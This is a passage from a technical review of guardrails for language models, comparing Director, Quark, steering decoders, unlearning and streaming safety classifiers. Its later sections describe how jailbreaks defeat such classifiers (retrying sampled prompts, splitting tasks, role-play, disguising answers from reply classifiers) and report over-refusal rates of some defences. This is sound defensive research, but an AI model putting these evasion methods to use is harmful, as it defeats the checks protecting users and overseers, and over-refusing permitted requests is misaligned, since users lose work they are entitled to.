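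Director's safety test has held up better over time because its judge is an ordinary model that Adolphs and colleagues could reuse. Their figures are therefore comparable with the original ones, despite the judge's other flaws.

Replacing Perspective does not necessarily remove its assumptions. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) scores its outputs with Detoxify, an open classifier. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify was trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. They also criticise OpenAI's moderation service, whose model may change without notice under the same name, as Perspective's did. Newer classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a written policy that defines what counts as harmful. This makes the definition visible, but laboratories that word their policies differently will again get scores they can't compare.

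### Harmless text by and about minorities

Results are hard to compare when the score drifts, and a biased score can make the guardrail harmful by training the model to avoid harmless text.

Jigsaw found in its own early evaluations that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Hartmann and colleagues summarise later studies that found similar errors for African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. Other studies found that Perspective labelled replies opposing hate speech as hateful and underrated implicit hate aimed at marginalised groups. The errors also vary by language. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

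When developers use such a classifier to clean training data, they remove more of these communities' harmless writing than of other people's. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the resulting models are worse at understanding those communities and at producing the language they use. If the same classifier is then used to evaluate the model, its scores won't reveal this loss, because it scores only the text the model writes.

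Quark could be especially sensitive to this bias because it ranks its samples. Suppose a harmless sentence about a gay couple gets a toxicity score of 0.15 and a similar sentence about a straight couple gets 0.05. Both scores are well below the usual threshold of 0.5. But only the best fifth of the pool gets the top reward token, and the cutoff gets stricter as training makes the pool less toxic. The sentence about the straight couple may then get the top token while the other does not. Over many samples, this would teach the model to mention gay couples less often when it writes with the top token, which is the one used to generate text for users.

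Director would pick up the bias from its labelled comments. If "gay" appears mostly in insults there, the classifier head may score the word low even in a friendly sentence, and a high decoding gamma magnifies the difference. The classifier sees the preceding text, so it could in principle learn to tell insults from harmless uses, but only if the training data contain enough harmless uses.

Neither original paper measured whether this happens, and their quality measures are poorly suited to detecting it. F1 on friendly small talk hardly changes if a chatbot avoids a few topics, and perplexity may even improve if the model uses more common language. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models inherit Perspective's biases, and Zheng and colleagues give a similar warning about Click.

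Perspective seems to have improved on some of these errors. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts, the words "black", "white" and "sex" were prominent in those that changed from toxic to non-toxic. Quark's reward came from the 2022 version, so the bias in the published models may be smaller than the early studies suggest. Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, and Hartmann and colleagues caution against assuming that its closed competitors are better.

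Current work still has this problem. *Detoxification for LLM* tests its method on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, and scores the results with Detoxify. Detoxify's documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities and says that it rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. On such a test, a model could lower its score by being less hostile to these groups or by no longer mentioning them. To tell which had happened, researchers would have to measure how often the model writes harmless text about each group, and in that group's dialect, before and after detoxification.

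Hartmann and colleagues want future classifiers to account for who is speaking, who the target is and what came before. Perspective scores a short text without that context, so a reclaimed slur between friends gets the same score as the same words from a stranger. A reward function with access to the context could let Quark keep the slur when it is used between friends and suppress it when it comes from a stranger. It would also require more personal data about speakers and targets, which Hartmann and colleagues name as one of the main obstacles.

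## What does each cost to build, run and change?

Director and Quark both require a training run before use. Director then adds some computation for each token it generates, but its operator can adjust it at any time. A Quark model runs like an ordinary language model, but changing it usually means retraining it.

| | Director | Quark |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Examples labelled as wanted or unwanted, plus ordinary text | Prompts and a reward function |
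| Training | The whole network and a new classifier head | The whole network, with repeated sampling and scoring |
| Published training cost | No figure | About 100 GPU hours for toxicity, 600 for repetition |
| Extra work when writing | One more output layer at every token | One more token in the prompt |
| Access needed | The model's weights | The model's weights |
| Changing the strength | Set a new gamma | Retrain |
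| Adding a rule | New labels and retraining | A new reward function and retraining |
| Switching it off | Set gamma to 0 | Go back to the original model |

### Labels or a reward function

Arora and colleagues reused datasets that other researchers had labelled for toxicity and contradictions. For repetition, they used a program to mark repeated phrases in GPT-2's output. A developer who wants to suppress another behaviour may have to collect examples first.

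Quark needs no labelled examples of its own, but people usually have to label text before anyone can build a reward function. *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, for instance, trained its reward model on two million comments that people had rated. A Quark developer can use somebody else's scoring service without seeing the data behind it, whereas a Director developer needs the labelled examples.

Quark's toxicity training relied on a service, Perspective, to score every sample. It may have produced up to 1.4 million samples, which would take 16 days to score at one request per second.

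Training with Quark took modest computing power. Lu and colleagues used four Nvidia Quadro RTX 8000 GPUs and report about 100 GPU hours for reducing toxicity, or roughly a day if the figure counts all four GPUs. Steering sentiment took about as long. Reducing repetition took about 600 GPU hours, although the model was only a sixth of the size, because training ran for 60,000 steps instead of 8,000 and the texts were longer. These figures presumably leave out the search for good settings.

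Arora and colleagues report no GPU hours for Director. Its training should take less GPU time per step than Quark's, because it does not pause to generate new text, which is slow because tokens are produced one at a time.

During training, Quark also has to keep a frozen copy of the original model in memory to compute its KL penalty. According to *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, PPO has to load both the original model and a value function in addition to the model it trains.

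### Seconds per reply

Arora and colleagues timed all their methods on the same two tasks. The figures are average seconds per reply:

| Method | Safety test | Contradiction test |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified chatbot | 0.228 | 0.195 |
| Reranker | 0.247 | 0.203 |
| Director | 0.316 | 0.190 |
| Director with label normalisation | 0.286 | 0.238 |
| Director with a frozen core | 0.523 | 0.238 |
| FUDGE | 1.988 | 7.347 |
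| PACER | 3.726 | 7.561 |

Director took 39% longer than the unmodified chatbot on the safety task and slightly less time on contradictions. Neither figure reliably measures Director's overhead, because its three versions differ only in how they were trained and do the same calculations at each token, yet their times on the safety task range from 0.286 to 0.523 seconds. Longer replies take more time, and the machine's speed may also have varied. Arora and colleagues argue that the overhead per token is close to zero. That is plausible given the design, but these timings can't confirm it.

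FUDGE and PACER took between 9 and 39 times as long as the unmodified chatbot, a gap too large for noise in the timings to explain. Both ran a classifier with 300 million parameters, three quarters the size of the chatbot, on ten candidates for every token. PACER was meant to be faster than FUDGE but was slower on both tasks.

That classifier also takes up memory alongside the chatbot. Director's head is smaller, and the proportion of parameters it adds shrinks as models grow. It adds about 51 million parameters (14%) to GPT-2 Medium, while the same design would add about 260 million (0.4%) to Meta's LLaMA 65B (2023).

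Quark takes the least computation to run of all the methods. It adds one reward token to the prompt and otherwise runs the same computation as the original model.

### What an operator can change later

With Director, an operator can choose a different gamma for each conversation, such as a high one for a children's product and a low one for a tool for crime writers. Gamma changes how strongly the classifier head affects decoding, but it can't make the head detect new kinds of unwanted text. If the operator also wants to avoid medical advice, the developer has to collect labels for it and retrain.

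A Quark operator can choose among several reward tokens, but all except the highest steer the model toward worse text. Making the model stricter than its best quantile requires another training run with more quantiles or a smaller KL weight. Leaving out the reward token doesn't restore the original model, because training changed all the weights. An operator who wants to be able to turn the guardrail off therefore has to store both models.

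Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the low-reward tokens before release, which takes little work. In the toxicity model, it means deleting four embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) of 1,280 numbers each, out of 774 million parameters. The developer may want to keep a private copy of the unedited model, because its ability to write toxic text on request is useful for producing training examples for a classifier.

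Neither paper tried to suppress several behaviours at once, and both leave this to future work. Director's formula extends easily on paper:

$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\; P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\; P_{\text{toxic}}(x_t)^{\gamma_1}\; P_{\text{contra}}(x_t)^{\gamma_2}$$

Here $P_{\text{toxic}}$ and $P_{\text{contra}}$ are the scores of two heads, one trained to avoid toxicity and the other to avoid contradictions. The operator could set the strength of each head separately. It is not yet known whether one shared core can serve all the heads without losing fluency.

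To train on more than one reward, Quark would need either a combined reward or a separate label for each. If a developer averages two rewards, a polite but repetitive reply with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 ranks the same as one that scores 0.6 on both. Separate labels avoid this, but five levels for each of two rewards make 25 combinations, and some of them would contain few samples.

### Steering a model without training it

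Director's main advantage over earlier decoding methods was speed. Much of that advantage has disappeared because the models developers want to steer have grown, while the classifiers those earlier methods use have stayed small.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* shows this most clearly. It adds a reward between 0 and 1, multiplied by an adjustable strength, to the logits of the likeliest tokens. Its reward model is the smallest GPT-2, whatever model it steers. The paper calculates the cost of generating text compared with the unsteered model:

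| Method | GPT-2 Large | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 4.0× | 4.00× |
| DExperts | 3.0× | 1.02× |
| GeDi | 1.9× | 1.01× |
| *Reward-Augmented Decoding* | 3.4× | 1.03× |

PPLM still takes a lot of compute because it has to run the main model backwards as well as forwards to work out how to change its activations. The other methods run small helpers, which add little compute relative to a model with 65 billion parameters.

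The same reward model worked for GPT-2 and for all the LLaMA models in the paper, so a developer can train it once and keep it when replacing the main model. Director's head works with only one network. The reward model method uses some extra memory because it stores intermediate results for every candidate it scores. A small reward model may also be less capable than the model it supervises. It can detect an insult, but it may not be able to detect whether a chemistry answer is dangerous.

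Newer preference-based methods often use a reward model as large as the main model, so the number of calls matters again. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* compares several such methods on summarising Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Methods that score each candidate separately called the reward model about 600 times per summary. The paper's method, FaRMA, scores all candidates at once, as Director does, and needed 53 calls.

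| Method | Main model | Average reward | Time for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | Unchanged | 0.98 | 2 minutes |
| Three methods that score candidates separately | Unchanged | 1.15 to 1.56 | 29 to 32 minutes |
| FaRMA | Unchanged | 2.05 | 5 minutes |
| PPO | Retrained | 2.05 | 2 minutes |
| DPO | Retrained | 2.08 | 2 minutes |

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains the model directly on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. The rewards come from a separate reward model and have standard errors of about 0.15, so the scores for FaRMA, PPO and DPO are too close to separate. FaRMA matched retraining in quality but took two and a half times as long to generate text. In a dialogue test, a reward model half the size cut the time from five minutes to three, but the average reward fell from 1.80 to 1.41.

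FaRMA also changes what a score for unfinished text means. FUDGE and Director estimate how text that begins this way usually turns out, while FaRMA trains its score to equal that of the best possible ending. It finds that score by comparing all next tokens, which is practical only because one call scores them all. This seems optimistic for safety, because an opening that nearly always leads to an insult can still get a high score if one polite ending exists. The steering therefore has to work at every later token too.

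Other work reduces the size of the helper. Troshin and colleagues replace Director's separate row of weights for each token with one square matrix, which has about one million parameters instead of 51 million for vectors of 1,024 numbers. SASA, the representation-based method in *Large Language Models can be Strong*, needs no second language model. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies one-pass scoring to models that answer questions about images, with one pass through the main model and one through the reward model per token.

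### One decoder, many ideas of toxicity

Steering during decoding makes it possible to give each user a different guardrail, which would be impractical if every user needed a retrained model. Coroi (2026), in *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tests this on an unchanged Llama model with eight billion parameters. Detoxify scores the 20 likeliest tokens for six kinds of toxicity, including profanity, threats and attacks on identity. The penalty for a token $v$ is

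$$\pi_u(v) = \alpha \sum_{c} w_{u,c} \, T_c(v)$$

where $T_c(v)$ is the score for category $c$ and $w_{u,c}$ is how much user $u$ dislikes that category. Coroi estimated these weights from ratings that people had given to chatbot replies in an earlier study. Since each category has its own weight, the method also does what Director's paper left to future work and controls several behaviours at once.

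The control can be precise. In one example, the unsteered model answered a question about a politician's censure by quoting a profanity in full, while the steered model gave the same facts but replaced most of the word with a blank.

The measured benefit is small. Coroi compared each reply's toxicity scores with a target, the scores of a reply that the same user had accepted. Three versions of the method reduced the average difference by 15% to 21%, but that difference was only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 without the method. The version that steers every user moved the reply further from the target on 31% of prompts.

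The evidence for personalisation is also modest. Coroi measured how well the reductions matched each user's weights, with 1 as a perfect match, but no users judged the results. The median match was 0.845 with the user's own weights and 0.765 with another random user's, so most of the match comes from preferences that users share.

Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point. Speed fell more, from 30.6 tokens per second to between 13 and 15. Detoxify is slow at scoring candidates because it reads text in both directions. Scoring only five candidates reduced the error about as much as Coroi's main setting did and kept the speed at 21 to 29 tokens per second, which suggests that the main setting was slower than necessary.

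### Making retraining cheaper

Several later methods have adapted Quark's idea of training on text with a reward label. Korbak and colleagues moved the labels into pretraining, which is only an option for developers building a model from scratch. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* mentions two 2023 methods for finished models. One turns human preferences into sentences and trains the model on them. The other trains only on samples with high rewards, which is simpler but made the output less varied when Lu and colleagues tried it with Quark.

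Lu and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters and suggested training fewer in future work. (*Reward-Augmented Decoding* mistakenly describes Quark as parameter-efficient.) Many of the same researchers took up this idea in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters* (2023). They used Quark, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a small adapter model that steers a much larger frozen model during decoding. Quark can therefore be used to build a decoding guardrail without retraining the large model.

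Preference optimisation has had more influence on practice. DPO needs no separate reward model and no new samples during training, and it loads only the model being trained and a frozen copy of the original. It also offers a crude way to handle several behaviours at once. People choosing the better of two replies can weigh rudeness, errors and repetition together, and a single training run covers everything that influenced their choices.

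The drawback is that an operator can't separate these qualities afterwards. If a company decides its model apologises too much, it needs new preference pairs and another training run.

### Unlearning without changing the weights

The distinction between steering and unlearning has become less clear. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, use steering to make a model behave as if it had never read certain texts. They train two small helpers, one on the texts to be forgotten and one on texts to be kept, and adjust the main model's logits by the difference:

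$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{main}} + \alpha \, (z_{\text{keep}} - z_{\text{forget}})$$

Suppose the main model gives the name of a novel's villain a logit of 7. The helper trained on the novel gives it 6, and the other helper gives it 1. With $\alpha$ at 1, the new logit is $7 - (6 - 1) = 2$, and the name becomes unlikely. If both helpers give a word the same logit, its logit in the main model stays the same. DExperts used the same arithmetic against toxicity in 2021.

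Merchant and Levy tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget facts about invented authors. They steered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with one-billion-parameter helper models. Steering got an overall score of 0.78 for forgetting, privacy and general usefulness combined, the same as a model trained without the facts. The best methods that change the weights scored 0.67. One of these was negative preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that trains only on unwanted text. Its usefulness score fell to 0.82, compared with 1.00 for steering.

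On another benchmark, steering was less effective at stopping the model from reproducing passages word for word. Simple filters can work well for this. *GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter. A classifier checks whether a prompt concerns forgotten material. If it does, the program looks up the phrases that the answer must not contain and blocks them, along with words of similar meaning, during decoding. In the paper's own tests on TOFU, the model forgot the facts better than with other methods and lost none of its general usefulness. In Merchant and Levy's test, GUARD scored 0.02, no better than the untreated model, but they asked the model to forget ten times as much and used different measures, so the results are not directly comparable.

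Running two helpers with $n$ parameters each alongside a main model with $N$ parameters increases computation by about $2n/N$. Two helpers of one billion parameters each therefore add about 20% to the computation of a ten-billion-parameter model. Merchant and Levy measured delays of less than 0.1% in most cases when the helpers ran on separate GPUs at the same time as the main model, though the operator has to pay for the extra hardware.

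Developers can also remove the helpers by distillation, which trains the main model to imitate its own steered output. On TOFU, the distilled model scored 0.73, slightly below the steered model but above the other methods that change the weights. Developers can therefore test a guardrail during decoding and build it into the weights later.

Merchant and Levy calculate when this pays off. If the text to be forgotten has $d$ tokens and distillation goes through it $e$ times, steering becomes the more expensive option once the model has processed

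$$I = \left(\frac{3N}{2n} + 1\right) e \, d$$

tokens. With a main model of eight billion parameters, helpers of one billion, a million tokens to forget and ten passes, the break-even point is 130 million tokens. At 500 tokens per reply, that is 260,000 replies. A popular chatbot would pass it quickly, while a bank that tests a trading strategy once might never reach it.

Merchant and Levy suggest that the same method could serve as a toxicity guardrail if one helper learned from toxic text, but they did not test this. They propose it for models that customers can reach only through a company's interface. However, steering needs the model's token probabilities, and they note elsewhere that many closed models don't reveal these. Liu and colleagues could steer GPT-3 from outside in 2021, but only the provider can steer many current closed models this way.

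### What deployed models use

Deployed chat models rely mainly on training. Rashid describes the usual sequence as pretraining on large amounts of text, then fine-tuning on labelled examples, and often a final stage that uses preference data and reinforcement learning. Neither Director nor Quark is part of this sequence, but Quark is closer to it because it also trains a model on its own scored output.

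The break-even calculation helps explain the preference for training. A provider that serves millions of people pays for a training run once, but pays even a 3% overhead on every reply. Training on preferences also covers many behaviours that nobody has built a token-level classifier for.

Providers use classifiers mostly to monitor conversations. A system like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++* checks whether an exchange is harmful and can stop it, but does not influence which words the language model generates. This keeps one advantage of decoding methods, because the provider can update the classifier without retraining the main model.

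Operators who build products on these models usually have no gamma or reward token to adjust. They write their rules into the prompt, which costs almost nothing and takes effect immediately. Coroi decided against this approach because an instruction gives no hard guarantee of what the model will write, though neither does a classifier that only makes toxic tokens less likely.

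## Can adversarial prompts defeat a classifier that steers decoding?

An adversarial prompt is an input that someone writes or searches for in order to make a model produce what its guardrails should prevent. Director's decoding rule shows how far such a prompt has to push the model. Dividing the rule for an unwanted token $u$ by the rule for a safe token $s$ cancels the factor $Z$, and taking logarithms gives

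$$\log\frac{P(u)}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P_{\text{LM}}(u)}{P_{\text{LM}}(s)} + \gamma \log\frac{P_{\text{class}}(u)}{P_{\text{class}}(s)}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the unwanted token after steering. The first term on the right is the language model's own log-odds, and the second is the classifier's correction.

In the earlier example, the classifier scored "stupid" at 0.2 and "right" at 0.9. With gamma at 5, the correction divides the odds of the insult by $(0.9/0.2)^5$, or about 1,845. Suppose a prompt makes the model favour the insult 999 to 1. After steering, the odds are 999 to 1,845, so the insult still has a 35% chance. The same prompt gives these chances under other conditions:

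| Scores of the unwanted and the safe token | Gamma 1 | Gamma 5 | Gamma 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 99.6% | 35% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A high gamma is a strong defence only when the classifier recognises the unwanted token, and otherwise gives almost no protection. It even helps the attacker if a prompt leads the classifier to rank the unwanted token above the safe one. Misleading the classifier is therefore the more promising attack.

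Director's language model head and classifier head both read the same vector $h$, which depends on the user's message, so a prompt that changes the language model's next-token probabilities can also change the classifier's scores. A separate classifier that receives only the reply is harder to influence this way, but it can misjudge replies whose meaning depends on the prompt.

Sampling also lets the attacker succeed by retrying the same prompt. If each attempt has a 35% chance of producing the insult, five attempts produce it at least once 88% of the time. With greedy decoding and only these two tokens to choose from, the 999-to-1 prompt would fail every time, but any prompt that pushed the odds past 1,845 to 1 would always succeed.

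Longer passages are harder to force. If a harmful answer needed ten separate unwanted tokens, each with an independent 35% chance, the full answer would appear fewer than 3 times in 100,000 attempts. But the chances are not independent. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text so far, so each unwanted token makes the next one more likely.

### Harm that no single token carries

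Dangerous instructions may consist of ordinary words such as "heat", "filter" and "wait", whereas an insult usually contains a recognizably offensive word. At most positions in such instructions, a classifier scores the possible next words about equally, so the correction term stays close to zero throughout the answer.

A good classifier should still detect within a few sentences where the answer is heading. Director can make little use of this, because only the relative scores of the possible next tokens affect its choice. Steering helps only if some token, perhaps the start of a refusal, scores clearly higher than the rest. A guardrail that can stop the answer avoids this problem by comparing the score with a fixed threshold.

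An attacker can also split a harmful task into questions that each look harmless. A classifier that judges each answer separately cannot catch this, whether it steers decoding or stops it.

Finally, anyone who controls the decoding can turn off Director's classifier by setting gamma to 0. Director can therefore protect a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, but not a model whose weights people can download. With the classifier off, the model would keep whatever safety the joint training had put into the language model itself, and that protection would depend on how well retraining resists attack.

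### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Arora and colleagues tested Director on toxic Wikipedia comments, and Zheng and colleagues tested it on dialogues in which people provoke a chatbot. It did better than most methods on the dialogues but still failed in 16% of them. People had written both sets of messages before Director existed. Nobody seems to have published a test with prompts optimised against Director, so the nearest evidence comes from newer defences.

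Much of that evidence comes from fixed attack sets. Researchers collect prompts that once worked against some model and run them against each defence. *TERM* (2026), for example, uses the same prepared attacks from seven families for every defence on a given model, so that differences in the results come from the defences. This method doesn't test adaptive attacks, in which an attacker studies a particular defence and keeps revising the prompt until it works.

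Even among fixed attacks, the choice of attacks can decide which defence looks best. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports results for two filters that screen prompts before the model answers. The first filter cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 79% to under 1%, while the second cut it only to 36%. Against another family, which succeeded 83% of the time without a filter, the first had no effect and the second cut the rate to zero. A third family succeeded about 60% of the time with or without either filter.

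Adaptive attackers do much more damage. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human attackers and automated methods fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences of various kinds. Nothing in Director's design suggests it would resist such attacks.

### Deciding before the first word

The defence closest to Director in name is Amazon's *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi), which makes a single decision about the prompt. It pairs each prompt with two possible replies, "Sure" and "Sorry", and computes a gradient for each pair. The gradient describes how every weight in the model would have to change to make that reply more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to produce similar gradients. If both of a new prompt's gradients are close enough to those of a few known unsafe prompts, the program fixes the first few tokens of the reply as "Sorry, I can't" and lets the model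 continue.

In the log-odds formula, this is an infinitely strong correction at the first few positions and none afterwards. It works under any sampling settings, and no prompt can outweigh it once the detector has flagged it. But a prompt that the detector misses faces no further defense, and an apology doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply is safe. Under the written policy in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a newer classifier for replies, a response that refuses first and then complies is unsafe.

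Chiniya and colleagues tested the method on three open models, Llama 2, Mixtral and Qwen 2. ToxicChat contains messages that real users sent to a chatbot. XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse. "Attack success" here is the share of unsafe prompts that the system did not refuse or flag.

| Method | Attack success, ToxicChat | False refusals, ToxicChat | Attack success, XSTest | False refusals, XSTest |
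|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no defence | 32.3% | 15.5% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| GradSafe | 33.6% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| SafeDecoding | 7.4% | 62.9% | 0.0% | 45.1% |
| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 27.3% | 2.5% | 9.0% | 3.3% |

GradSafe is an earlier detector that uses only the "Sure" gradient. Compared with GradSafe, the new method roughly halved false refusals on XSTest but let nearly twice as many unsafe prompts through. On ToxicChat, it allowed fewer successful attacks but produced more false refusals. The paper's headline claim of 52% fewer false refusals at similar detection rates therefore fits only one of the two datasets.

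Of the defences in the table, SafeDecoding is the most relevant to Director. *TrajGuard* (2026) groups it with methods that use a safety model to reweight tokens during decoding, as Director's classifier does. SafeDecoding stopped more unsafe prompts than any other defence in the table, but it also refused almost half of the harmless prompts in one dataset and well over half in the other. Director faces the same trade-off when an operator raises gamma, although its replies tend to become bland rather than turn into refusals.

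On a third dataset, AdvBench, the Amazon method let through 0.19% of prompts, or about one in 520. AdvBench is a fixed list of harmful requests, and the models refused all but 0.5% of them with no added defence. Chiniya and colleagues call the 0.19% result robust "even under adaptive adversarial conditions", but it gives almost no evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who knows how the detector works.

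The detector adds little overhead. It delays the first token by 13 to 18 milliseconds, about 15% to 18% of the usual wait, and doesn't slow later tokens. It also needs extra memory for the gradients. All the tests used single messages, so they don't show how well the detector works when an attacker builds up to a request over several turns.

### Judging the text as it streams

Some later systems also intervene at every token, as Director does. *Root Defence Strategies* (2024) uses a classifier to rescore the candidates at each step and picks the best. ShieldHead, as *TrajGuard* describes it, adds a token-level safety head to the language model and removes risky candidates. Removal is stricter than Director's method because a removed token cannot appear, however strongly the prompt favours it, but it still depends on the classifier recognising the token as risky.

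A more common design today scores the text so far and stops the answer if the score is too high. This classifier can use a much smaller head than Director's because it doesn't compare candidates. The head in *HaloGuard 2.0* has two rows of 1,024 weights, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe", on top of a separate model with 0.8 billion parameters. *SafeSpec* (2026) attaches its head to the main model, as Director does, and adds about 33 million parameters to a model with 70 billion, less than 0.05%.

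The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, by Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a streaming classifier that is separate from the main model and comes in three sizes. It has two heads. One judges the user's complete prompt, and the other judges each token of the reply as the main model writes it. Both sort text into safe, unsafe and "controversial", so an operator can decide how to treat borderline cases. To avoid false alarms from a single odd token, the system flags a reply only after two bad tokens in a row.

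Zhao and colleagues also avoid Director's practice of copying one label to every token. To find where a reply becomes unsafe, they cut it off after each token and have several models finish it. If at least 85% of the completions are unsafe or controversial, the cut-off text is flagged. A large language model then checks whether the flagged text is already unsafe, because some models might write something harmful after any opening. The first token at which the text fails both tests is labeled bad, along with every token after it.

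Reading only part of a reply makes the classifier slightly worse. On English replies, the version with four billion parameters averaged an F1 of 81.8, compared with 83.7 for a version that reads the finished reply. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe replies that the classifier flags. Both averages use the better of a strict and a lenient setting on each benchmark, so an operator who must choose one setting should expect slightly lower scores. F1 also doesn't measure how often the system would interrupt ordinary users.

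Streaming detection is useful only if it is quick, because users can read the text as it appears. In 86% of 813 test replies, the classifier flagged its first token in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the problem. When the text included a model's reasoning before its answer, the classifier detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens only 67% of the time.

To test the classifier as a working guardrail, Zhao and colleagues combined it with a system that holds back 40 tokens from the user. When the classifier flags something, the system discards the recent text and steers the model towards a safer continuation, with up to five retries. They tested this on a small Qwen model with prepared jailbreak prompts. Without a reasoning stage, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7% according to one automatic judge, and from 64.7% to 95.7% according to another.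 With reasoning, it rose from 43.8% to 72.0% according to the first judge. The system added an average delay of 70 tokens without reasoning and 101 with it.

That is a large improvement over a weak starting point. But by the stricter judge, one reply in seven was still unsafe even in the easier case, and none of the attacks had been designed to target this classifier. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing, obfuscation or manipulated context may get past it.

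Their report also shows why attack success means little without a refusal rate. In a separate experiment, they trained a model with the classifier's verdict as its only reward, and it reached a safety rate of 99.7% but a refusal rate of 96.6%.

### Paying people to break in

Anthropic has published the most informative tests, because it paid people to attack its classifiers and told them how the system worked. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. Language models generate training examples from this list, which the researchers translate, paraphrase and rewrite in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier trained on these examples screens the prompt, and another scores the reply as it is generated and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

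The second classifier's training resembles Director's. At every token, the classifier predicts through a sigmoid whether the complete text will be harmful, so every position in a text again gets the same label. Its loss, like Director's, adds this classification term to ordinary next-token prediction. But Sharma and colleagues include next-token prediction only to keep the classifier's training stable, since a different model writes the reply. For part of the training, they also replace the current score with the highest score so far. This matches how the system works in practice, because once it has stopped a reply, later harmless text can't restore it.

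The attackers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of 405 people invited, about 183 took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports described a strategy that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any commercial product.

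Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of the attackers' prompts with parts of the system removed. With only the model's own safety training, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. The prompt classifier alone reduced this to 2%, which was most of the improvement, and adding the reply classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, was far more practical. It cut the success rate of a large set of generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though refusals of chemistry questions rose more. Running the model took 23.7% more compute.

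Anthropic then invited the public to attack a model guarded by this technique. According to Anthropic's February 2025 post, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to make the model answer eight chemical-weapons questions. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used something close to one. Successful strategies included role-play and disguising the answer so the reply classifier would not recognise it.

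Only 4.4% of prepared attacks had succeeded, but some of the 339 determined people who attacked the classifiers still succeeded. Some conditions favoured them. They received automatic grades showing whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would find out only by following the instructions, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product, Anthropic could have watched for accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and used their attempts as training data.

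A guardrail that stops replies can also fail because of a bug in the software that stops them. In the earlier contest, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

### Putting prompt and reply together

Further attacks on this design led to a successor system. Some attackers spread a harmful request across a long, harmless-looking text and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that had no access to the prompt. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt.

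Director's classifier also has access to both the prompt and the reply, but most of its safety examples were single remarks, so it had little opportunity to learn how a prompt can change a reply's meaning.

To reduce computation, the final system begins with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activations at every token. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that such a probe needs about a twenty-thousandth of the computation of a separate four-billion-parameter classifier. Only exchanges that the probe flags, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a larger classifier, and the system averages the two scores. Director saved computation in the same way, by putting its classifier on the language model's core, but here the core stays frozen. The probe nearly matched the larger classifier on about 7,000 recorded attacks, and their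 mistakes differed enough that the two worked better together.

The researchers compared four versions of the system. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it makes the system answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
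| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The computing overhead has clearly fallen. If the first system added roughly the 23.7% reported in 2025, the last one adds less than 1%. Its refusal rate of 0.050% comes from a month in which it scored real traffic. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the false refusal rate could be lower. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers did, so the remaining false refusals probably affect mostly scientists and students.

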